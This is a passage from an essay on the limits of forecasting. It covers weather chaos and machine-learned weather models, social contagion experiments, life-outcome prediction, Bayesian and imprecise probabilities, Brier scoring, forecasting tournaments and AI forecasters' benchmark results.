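Suppose the error in a temperature forecast starts at half a degree and doubles every two days. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of four degrees, the forecast is useful for six days, because the error has to double three times to reach that limit. Each halving of the initial error adds only two days, so measurements ten times as accurate would add 6.6 days.

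This formula sets no final limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) argued that the atmosphere may have one, because d is not the same for all errors. An error about a single thundercloud doubles much faster than an error about a storm a thousand kilometres across. The small error soon becomes as large as it can get, then causes errors in the forecast of somewhat larger features, and those cause errors in the forecast of still larger ones.

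Suppose errors take four days to spread from features 1,000 kilometres across to features 2,000 kilometres across, and each halving of the size shortens that time by 37%, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. The steps then take 4, 2.5, 1.6 and 1 days, and so on. If we observed everything down to 125 kilometres, the forecast would last about 9.1 days. Observing everything down to the smallest eddy would extend it only to 10.8 days, because the infinitely many remaining steps add up to 1.7 days. In Lorenz's own model, the limits of prediction were about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. He concluded that such a system is "observationally indistinguishable" from one that involves chance, even though its equations contain none.

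The sum stays finite only if the steps keep getting shorter, which depends on how much of the atmosphere's energy is in its small motions. If energy falls off steeply enough as motions get smaller, every step takes about the same time and finer observations keep extending the forecast. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, meteorologists widely accept Lorenz's theory but have doubts about his model, mainly because he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that does not suit those equations. Durran and Gingrich (2014) add that errors in large features may often limit regional forecasts more than errors that began at the smallest scales.

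#### Tests with machine-learned weather models

AI weather models have reopened the question. Models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather learn how one state of the atmosphere follows another from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather, instead of solving physical equations. On many measures, their forecasts are better than the best physics-based ones.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to look for starting states that produce better forecasts. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. All 732 forecasts improved, and error after ten days fell by 86%. For 61 of the start times, they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns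 then remained useful for 27.5 days, well beyond the traditional limit of about two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least that long, and that rapid error growth at small scales may have little effect on it. But they needed to know the outcome to find the right starting state. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, so nobody could have identified those starting states at the time. Lorenz (1975) had explained that if observations cannot show which of several starting states is the true one, there is no basis for saying which later state will follow. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. After four days, the adjustments had cut the error by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather.

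These models may also be unable to test Lorenz's limit. In physics-based simulations, the smaller an initial difference is, the faster it grows at first. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack this behaviour, and they attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested the explanation on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced the rapid growth of small errors. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at longer intervals, did not, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately.

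Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. The version that advances a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances an hour at a time does so for only 2 days, although its small errors grow more realistically. This comparison is less clean, because the hourly version has to run 24 times to cover a day, and each run carries forward the errors of the last. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to run the weather backwards, with some skill for 6.5 days. This should be practically impossible with the physical equations, because small errors grow explosively when time is reversed. The networks therefore seem to have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. Such a model can still forecast well, but if it leaves out thunderclouds, it can't be used to measure how much they limit forecasts.

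Newer models produce many possible forecasts instead of one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 forecasts from each of four such models, all from a single start date. In all four, uncertainty spread from small features to large ones, as it should. One model, NeuralGCM-ENS, began with unrealistically little uncertainty about small features, and that uncertainty did not grow as quickly as theory requires. The other three began with about as much small-scale uncertainty as there can be, so the experiment could not show whether theirs would also grow too slowly.

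More and better observations would still help. Cutting the initial error in today's forecasts by 90% would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days, according to earlier work cited by Vonich and Hakim. It is not known whether observations could extend them much further.

#### Why climate is easier than weather

Small errors grow until a weather forecast is no longer useful, but the forecaster can still get a base rate from the record of past weather. Pilditch's walker in London cannot find out three weeks ahead whether it will rain on a particular November afternoon, but still knows how often it rains in that month. The uncertainty about that afternoon is therefore quantified rather than deep.

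The same applies to climate, which is the statistics of weather over decades. If climate scientists run a model twice from slightly different starting points, the daily weather in the two runs soon differs completely. But the average July temperature and the number of heatwaves over 30 years will be similar, because they depend on sunlight, greenhouse gases and the slow movement of heat into the oceans, which are the same in both runs.

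Greenhouse gases are changing the statistics of the climate, so scientists combine past records with physical models. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that with very low emissions the world would be 1.4°C warmer in 2081–2100 than in the late nineteenth century, with a very likely range of 1.0 to 1.8°C. With very high emissions it would be 4.4°C warmer, with a very likely range of 3.3 to 5.7°C. The panel did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, because emissions depend on policies and technologies that people have yet to choose. Better data on clouds and oceans could narrow the range for each scenario, but would not help predict which scenario will occur.

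### Success that feeds on itself

In *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006), the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in a sense reran history. They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned visitors to nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight, called "worlds", also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

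The winning songs varied from world to world, which would not have happened if quality alone determined success. The gap between hits and flops was also larger than in the group that saw no download counts. Both effects became stronger when the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity. The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came 26th among the visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered to some extent, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

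An urn containing one red and one blue ball shows how this can happen. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles down, as the share of heads does in repeated coin tosses, but it can settle at any value. Before the first draw, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Early draws have a lasting effect because each one makes its colour more likely to be drawn again. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, there is a 95% chance that the final share will be between about 60% and 78%.

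More data about the songs would not have helped predict which one would win in a given world, because all eight worlds had the same songs and similar listeners. Early download counts would have helped a great deal. But a forecast based on them can be made only after songs have begun to succeed, so a record company could not use it to decide which song to sign.

#### Missing data or real chance?

Outside an experiment, we see events unfold only once, so a failed forecast could mean that the forecaster lacked data or that the outcome was a matter of chance. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to separate these explanations by predicting how often Twitter users would share a posted link. They had 852 million posts by 51 million users from February 2015. They trained a model on the first three weeks and used it to make forecasts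 for the last week, using only information available before each post.

The forecasts were scored by R², which is 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average and 1 if they are perfect. Information about the content of the link, including how widely people had shared it before, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting it, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding how often others had shared that person's earlier posts raised R² to 0.42, and to 0.48 for a smaller set of posts with more complete information. At an R² of 0.48, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 72% as large as it would have been from always guessing the average.

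Martin and colleagues describe an earlier study whose model explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts. Yet its predictions were almost perfectly correct on average, with an R² of 0.98 between predicted and actual sizes. Posts that were predicted to do well did so as a group, but the model could not identify which of them would take off.

Martin and colleagues noticed that the poster's past success alone predicted almost as well as everything else combined, and they suspected that most of the remaining error was chance. But they may have lacked some quite different kind of information, so they simulated a network of 7 million users in which they knew exactly who started each chain of sharing and how infectious the content was. When all the content was equally infectious, at a level that matched Twitter, the best possible R² was 0.93. When infectiousness varied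 by just 15% from item to item, it fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew the exact value for each item. More infectious items can spread much further, and their reach varies more. Errors in measuring infectiousness reduced R² further.

The simulation shows that a forecaster could know everything relevant about a message and its sender and still fail to predict much of the outcome. The real limit for Twitter may not be 0.60, because the model of sharing was very simple and a few huge successes can strongly affect R². The simulation also used random numbers to decide whether each user passed a message on, in place of real causes such as being asleep or in a meeting. More data about such causes would reduce the error, but nobody could collect enough of it before the message was sent.

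*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the limits of prediction, makes the same point about systems with many interacting parts. According to the review, researchers can find the statistical law that relates a stimulus to the response, but cannot predict exactly how strong the response to a single stimulus will be. A forecast of a single response therefore has to be a probability. For example, a publisher who knows how often similar messages spread widely can estimate the chance that the next one will, provided that people keep using the network in much the same way.

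### Causes that nobody measured

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and many colleagues described in 2020, tested how well researchers could predict a child's later life from detailed data on the child's early years. The organisers had followed several thousand American families since the birth of a child around 2000. They gave other researchers 12,942 variables covering the child's life up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The entrants could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the forecasts on families whose outcomes they had kept hidden.

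The challenge attracted 160 teams. The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and for grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. For grades, the exact figure was 0.19, which means that the most successful model had a typical error only 10% smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child. (The scores for different outcomes are hard to compare, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. Only 6% of the families whose outcomes the teams could see had experienced an eviction.)

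To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately chose many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. They use invented names for the children:

- Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered.
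- Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the last survey that the model could use. She later dropped out of school.
- Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and other relatives helped, but the surveys had not recorded this network.
- Hennessey reported 1.25 instead of 2.71. She had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the worst answer available, and it did not convey that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

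These stories are plausible, but interviews after the event can make an outcome seem easier to explain than it was. Many children who lose a parent stay in school. Lundberg and colleagues took some precautions, such as keeping the child's grades from the main interviewer. They also looked for a few extra questions that would have made the predictions much better, but found none.

To work out whether more data would help, Lundberg and colleagues split the prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error arises because children who look identical in the data have different outcomes, and no method can remove it without new variables. Learning error arises because the model's estimate of the average outcome for children of a given description is wrong. Data on more children would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase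 learning error, because the model would have to learn about many more kinds of children from the same number of cases.

If each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, a child could be described in 2^12,942 ways, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The teams had 2,121 children to learn from. Even if an expert reduced the list to 1,000 variables and allowed them to interact only in pairs, the model would still have 500,500 effects to estimate.

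Researchers can estimate the difference in average grades between two large groups of children quite accurately, even when they cannot predict any one child's grades. They can also estimate the probability that a child with certain broad characteristics will do badly, from how often such children do. But the more fully they describe the child, the fewer similar children there are, and the less reliable that frequency becomes. A complete description fits only one child. Knight gave a similar reason for saying that we cannot measure the uncertainty of a nearly unique case.

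A survey taken when Bella and Charles were nine could not have recorded the death of Bella's father or Charles's move to the basement. A forecaster could still have allowed for such events, since deaths and distractions happen at roughly known rates. It is harder to allow for events of a kind that has never happened before.

### New knowledge and reactions to forecasts

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that some such events are unpredictable in principle. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the idea that history follows laws that let us predict its course. He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that we cannot predict the future course of history.

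The premise about scientific knowledge needs the most support. Popper argued that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, because it can get them only by doing the work. If we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He thought the same was true of a society of predictors. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, this person has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and so has already invented the wheel.

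Popper's argument seems to show that we cannot predict the full content of a discovery, but it rules out much less than its conclusion suggests. We can often say what a discovery will achieve without knowing how it will work. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade, before NASA had chosen a way to do it. Mathematicians understood Fermat's last theorem for more than three centuries before anyone proved it, and could have bet on whether a proof would come by a certain date. We can also forecast the pace of progress without knowing the ideas behind it, as Farmer and Lafond did with the falling cost of solar panels. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, Popper's argument implies that we cannot write the idea down, but we may still be able to estimate whether someone will have it.

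Popper accepted some of these limits. He said that he had ruled out only predictions of historical developments that the growth of knowledge might influence. An economist could still predict that certain things would happen under certain conditions.

The argument is a stronger objection to forecasting when new knowledge adds a possibility that nobody had considered. A forecaster in 1930 who estimated the deaths in future wars could not have allowed for nuclear weapons, because physicists had not yet discovered nuclear fission. No amount of data on earlier wars would have helped. The result is deep uncertainty, which affects forecasts of totals as much as forecasts of particular events.

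Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the Greek legend in which a father's attempt to escape a prophecy helps to fulfil it. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a warning about an epidemic can prevent it by persuading people to stay at home.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecaster can sometimes take such reactions into account. Suppose that a forecaster announces the share of drivers who will cross a bridge. If the forecast were 0%, 90% of drivers would cross, and this share falls steadily to 30% as the forecast rises to 100%. If the forecast is p, the share who cross is therefore 0.9 − 0.6p. A forecast of 80% would lead only 42% to cross. The forecaster can instead solve p = 0.9 − 0.6p and announce 56.25%, which is the share who would then cross.

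A correct traffic forecast for the bridge exists because the reactions of thousands of drivers add up to a smooth curve. A single person's reactions may not form such a curve. A general could read a published forecast of whether he will attack in the north or the south, and then attack in the other. Every definite forecast would be wrong, so the forecaster could do no better than give even odds. Data on past reactions would help with the bridge, where the forecaster can publish a forecast every day and see how drivers respond. For an event that happens only once, there may be no past reactions to study.

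### The number of combinations

Pilditch attributes much of the difficulty of predicting particular events to the number of possibilities. In his example, an analyst considers the capability of computer hardware, the government's regulatory policy and the rate of AI development, each with ten possible states. He calculates that this gives 10^((10×10)+10+10), or 10^120, possible worlds.

There are 1,000 possible worlds, not 10^120, because three variables with ten states each can be combined in 10 × 10 × 10 ways. A spreadsheet can list them all. Pilditch's method for his umbrella example, raising the number of values to the power of the number of variables, gives the same answer. The figure of 10^120 would be the number of ways to fill in a table with 120 entries if each entry could take ten values. One hundred of the entries would be for the pairings of hardware and policy, and the other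 twenty for the states of each separately. Each way of filling in the table is a different *model* of how hardware and policy affect AI development, not a different future.

Pilditch's broader point is partly right, because an analyst does have to choose between a huge number of models, and real problems have many more than three variables. But a large number of possibilities does not by itself prevent anyone from estimating a total, as the coin tosses showed. If the analyst trusts a model, a computer can estimate the probability of any outcome by sampling from the possible futures without listing them. With 10,000 random runs, the estimate will be within about one percentage point 95% of the time, however many variables there are. He mentions that such sampling methods have made some progress.

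Assumptions can also reduce the number of models. If hardware and policy each have a steady effect on AI development and the effects add up, the analyst needs only three numbers instead of 120 table entries, and a few dozen observations may be enough to estimate them. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge could not rely on any such simple rule, so the number of combinations was a serious obstacle for them. Knowing something about the structure of the problem helps more here than extra data does. But if the simple rule is wrong, the forecaster will have a precise estimate from a bad model.

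### Particular events that we can predict

Some particular events are easier to predict than almost any total. On 2 August 2027, the Moon will completely cover the Sun for more than six minutes as seen from Luxor in Egypt. Astronomers can predict the time to within seconds and map the shadow's path because only a few bodies affect an eclipse, the laws of their motion are well known, and people's beliefs about an eclipse don't change it.

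The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them grow extremely slowly. According to the astronomer Jacques Laskar, who demonstrated this chaos in 1989, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 million kilometres in 100 million years. That is about 33 doublings, or one about every three million years, so the error barely grows before an eclipse next year. Whether chaos matters for a forecast therefore depends on how far ahead the predicted event is compared with the doubling time.

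People also make some events predictable on purpose. The next presidential election in the United States will take place on 7 November 2028, because the law sets the date and thousands of officials, candidates and broadcasters plan around it. Forecasting the date publicly helps make the forecast true, because people plan around it. The winner of the same election is much harder to predict. Asking whether an event is predictable may therefore be too crude, since who is involved and where, how and when it happens can be predictable to quite different degrees.

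The examples below fall into all four combinations, for the reasons given:

| | A trusted probability is available | No trusted probability is available |
|---|---|---|
| **General course** | The average temperature of the 2090s, for a stated level of emissions: daily accidents cancel out and known physics limits the result | The average temperature of the 2090s, with no such assumption: it depends on policies and inventions that do not exist yet |
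| **Particular event** | Rain in London on a given afternoon three weeks away: the specific forecast is useless, but the base rate remains. The eclipse of August 2027: errors grow too slowly to matter | The content of the next great theory in physics, and who will think of it: nobody can list the possibilities |

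## Can a one-off event be given a probability?

In January 2015 the price of oil fell below $45 a barrel, less than half of what it had been a couple of years earlier, and hardly any forecaster had expected it. According to Makridakis and Bakas in *Forecasting and Uncertainty*, nobody could have predicted when the price would fall or how far, but past prices showed that such a fall was possible. Oil had gone from $38 to $11.50 between 1981 and 1986, and from $40 to under $15 between 1990 and 1992. A forecaster in 2013 might have looked at those falls and put the chance of another within three years at, say, 15%. That estimate could have helped an oil-exporting country decide how much to save, without predicting that the price would fall.

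Two earlier falls provide little data, and many events have no precedent. When people asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever left it. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, count John Stuart Mill and Keynes among those who doubted that such a unique event can have a probability. Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of belief, think it can.

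### Probabilities as betting odds

In the 1920s and early 1930s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed measuring a belief by the bets a person would make on it. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the government falls this year. If someone would either buy or sell it at 30p, their credence (degree of belief expressed as a probability) that the government will fall this year is 0.3. This method requires no record of similar governments.

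Suppose someone names prices at which they would either buy or sell two tickets, one that pays £1 if the government falls and one that pays £1 if it survives. If they price each ticket at 60p, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for £1.20 and pay out only £1 whatever happens. If they price each at 40p, the bookmaker can buy both for 80p and collect £1. They can avoid a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £1, and similar bets would guarantee a loss if their prices broke any other rule of probability. If their prices obey all the rules, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from them.

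The argument assumes that the person has one price at which they would both buy and sell, and accepts every bet at that price. It also assumes that they value each extra pound equally, so that two bets they like separately are still attractive together, and that someone can tell afterwards who won. The single price is the most doubtful assumption. A cautious person who would pay at most 20p for the ticket, and would not sell it for less than 50p, cannot be trapped with it and has no single credence.

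Betting prices can be consistent and still be unreasonable. A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from someone who is 99% sure that aliens will land tomorrow and 1% sure that they won't. So the betting argument shows that people can have credences about unique events, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to trust those credences.

Leonard Savage made the most influential version of the Bayesian case in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), starting from choices between actions rather than from prices. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy seven conditions acts as if they assigned each event a single probability and chose the action with the highest expected value to them. One condition, the sure-thing principle, implies that if two bets pay the same amount when a yellow ball comes up, the size of that payment should not affect which bet a person prefers.

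### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described choices in which many reasonable people deliberately violate Savage's conditions. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four possible bets:

| Bet | Wins $100 if the ball is | Expected winnings if 30 balls are black | Expected winnings in the worst case |
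|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | $33 | $33 |
| 2 | Black | $33 | $0 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | $67 | $33 |
| 4 | Black or yellow | $67 | $67 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If they are choosing by probability, the first preference means they think red is more likely than black. The second means they think "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both preferences. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with an added $100 for a yellow ball.

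Ellsberg tried problems like this on leading decision theorists, including Savage, who violated his own axioms. Ellsberg suggested that people give extra weight to the worst case without expecting it to happen. For example, if they value each bet halfway between the last two columns of the table, the four bets are worth about $33, $17, $50 and $67, which explains both preferences.

Howard Raiffa was tempted by the same choices but thought they were a mistake. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before the draw. Ticket A gives bet 1 if the coin lands heads and bet 4 if it lands tails. Ticket B gives bet 2 for heads and bet 3 for tails. A person with the usual preferences would rather hold ticket A however the coin lands. Yet for every colour of ball, each ticket wins for exactly one result of the toss, so both have a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mix of balls in the urn.

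Raiffa's argument shows that the preferences have a drawback, but people may have a good reason for them outside the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's proposal that people are habitually suspicious, since anyone who offers a bet on an urn of unknown contents may know what is in it. Soares (2014), in *Knightian uncertainty*, similarly argues that a Bayesian can avoid such bets without giving up expected value. The encyclopedia also cites experiments in which these preferences were less common than people usually suppose.

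### How much evidence is behind the number

Forty years before Ellsberg, Keynes compared an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls to one with unknown proportions. He gave drawing a white ball a probability of one half in both cases, but thought the argument for this had more "weight" in the first. In his view, new evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

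Two coins show why weight matters. The first coin is known to be fair. The second has an unknown bias, and the forecaster considers every possible chance of heads, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. For both coins, the forecaster's credence that the next toss will be heads is 0.5. For the second coin, after h heads in n tosses, it becomes

(h + 1)/(n + 2)

The credence for the second coin is 2/3 after one head, 3/4 after two and 4/5 after three. The credence for the fair coin is still 1/2 after three heads. That credence is resilient, meaning that new evidence would hardly change it, whereas the credence for the second coin is fragile. *Ways of describing the "trustworthiness" of probabilities*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes a talk in which the philosopher Amanda Askell makes the same contrast between an untested coin and one that someone has tossed a million times.

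The two coins have the same probability of heads on one toss, but the forecasts for many tosses differ. In 100 tosses, the fair coin has about a 96% chance of giving between 40 and 60 heads. For the second coin, every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance is 21%. Anyone betting on the second coin should also be willing to pay to see a few tosses first, which would be a waste of money with the fair coin.

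Merely stating a credence is therefore not enough to quantify an uncertainty in Pilditch's sense. "There is a 50% chance" could describe either coin.

Even the second coin has more structure than many real questions, because the forecaster assumed that every bias was equally likely. "Equally likely" can be ambiguous. Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes of unknown size, with sides of up to, say, one metre. If every length is equally likely, the next cube has a 50% chance of having sides under half a metre. If every volume is equally likely, the chance is 12.5%, because a cube with half-metre sides has an eighth of the maximum volume. Not knowing the cube's size gives the forecaster no reason to choose one assumption over the other.

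### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians therefore represent a belief by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. In Ellsberg's problem, all the members agree that the chance of red is 1/3, but their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3.

Evidence can narrow such a range. Suppose each committee member starts as if they had already seen two tosses of the unknown coin, but they disagree about how many were heads (fractions are allowed). At first, their probabilities for heads range from 0 to 100%. After three heads in a row the range is 60% to 100%, and after 50 heads in 100 tosses it is only 49% to 51%. The width of the range shows how little evidence there is, which a single credence cannot show.

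The method fails if the committee includes members who are too stubborn. A member who starts out as if they had already seen a million tails will hardly change their mind after seeing three heads, or even three hundred, so the range stays wide. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that belief inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs, and that ranges work better than single probabilities for puzzles like the cube factory.

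The main objection to giving a range of probabilities instead of a single one is that it can lead to bad decisions. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers someone who is offered two bets in quick succession. The first loses $10 if a statement is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single credence will find at least one of the bets attractive. But someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80% may refuse both because each could be a bad bet, and so miss the guaranteed $5.

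A defender of ranges can reply that a sensible person would plan ahead and take both bets. This reply answers Elga's example, but it requires a decision rule as well as a range, and philosophers do not agree on one. A forecaster can still report a range without such a rule, and a range is often more informative than a single number. But the person who acts on it may have to weigh the possibilities in some way.

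### How to score a forecast of a unique event

No single event can show that a probability was right. If a forecaster gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of lasting until the end of March, and it collapses in February, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Judging it requires looking at other forecasts by the same person.

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is

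(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The ceasefire forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the ceasefire lasts and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it collapses. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Suppose the forecaster gives 80% to ten unrelated events. If eight of them happen, the average score is 0.16. If only five happen, it is 0.34, which is worse than always saying 50%. The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that the chance is 70% expects to score 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%, and 0.30 by claiming certainty. (Some tournaments count the event and its failure to happen separately, which doubles all of these figures.)

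Even Knight's nearly unique cases can be grouped for scoring by the probability a forecaster gave them. A ceasefire, an election and a bond price may have nothing else in common, but if the same person gave each an 80% chance, the outcomes together show whether that person's 80% forecasts can be trusted. This record is evidence about the forecaster, though, and may not apply to a question that requires different knowledge.

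### The intelligence tournament

The largest test of such forecasts was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on political and economic questions (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). One of them, the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to training or to teams. It then combined their forecasts, giving more weight to people who had done well. At the end of each year, it put the top 2% of forecasters into teams of "superforecasters".

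The project won. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that its average Brier scores on more than 400 questions over four years were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the rival teams and a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and Mellers are describing their own success, but IARPA oversaw the collection and scoring of the forecasts.

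Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of the superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If they had merely been lucky, most of them would have fallen back towards the average. Chang and colleagues found that training also helped, with a course of less than an hour improving Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

The numbers also carried more information than words would have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the tournament to the coarse categories that analysts express with words such as "likely". The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, even after the researchers set aside extreme probabilities and short-range questions. This is good evidence against the view that a number such as 65% is only false precision. In *Bringing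 probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (2017), Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic add that it is hard to hold anyone to a forecast made in vague words.

Most officials are worse at this than the volunteers the project selected. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Weather forecasters, by contrast, are well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance of rain. They learn the outcome of every forecast within days, whereas an official may never learn whether a predicted event happened.

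#### Which questions it asked

The organisers chose questions that people could answer and learn from. Each had a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the outcome, and most closed within months. Experts also removed questions about outcomes they thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues describe whether American shares will rise tomorrow as too hard a question for skill to make much difference, and whether a nuclear war will kill more than 100 million people tomorrow as too easy. Suitable questions included whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013 and how many people would die in naval clashes in the South China Sea.

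The tournament shows that people can give useful probabilities to particular events in politics, one of the most complex systems there is, so Pilditch's rule is too strict if it forbids this. But each question named the event in advance and could be answered yes or no, or with one of a few options. Forecasters did not have to predict, from unlimited possibilities, who would start a naval clash, where and how.

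#### Forecasts of several years

Forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they predict, but not all at the same rate. *Superforecasting* reports that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier two-decade study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

Long-range results are scarce because researchers have to wait for them. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the few, scoring 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting changes to national borders. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair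 chance. The study therefore shows that skill over decades is possible on some questions, but it provides little evidence about fast-moving ones.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now compete on similar questions. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, takes questions from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices and temperatures. Every question is about the future when it is asked, so a model cannot have seen the answer in its training data. In October 2025 the institute reported Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It extrapolated the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the gap may already have closed.

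Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between bots and people. Its professional forecasters beat the best bots in each quarterly contest from summer 2024 to spring 2025. In its Summer 2025 cup, which was open to everyone, a bot from the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants.

Language models therefore have some of the proven competence that Pilditch found lacking, at least on questions with clear answers. But the scores so far come mostly from forecasts made days or months ahead, and an AI system that forecasts share prices well has no more of a track record on unprecedented events than a person has.

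### Rare and extreme events

Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo objected in 2022 that forecasting tournaments test the wrong thing. When a few extreme events cause most of the damage, the possible severity of an event matters most, and a yes-or-no forecast leaves it out. For example, a forecast of the chance that a new war will be large does not distinguish a war of 30,000 deaths from one of 16 million. They called the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade" and recommended a branch of statistics that deals with extremes.

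Tetlock and colleagues replied that nobody had designed the tournaments for that purpose. Better short-range forecasts can still help, because small events may be early warnings of large ones. They ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a good track record.

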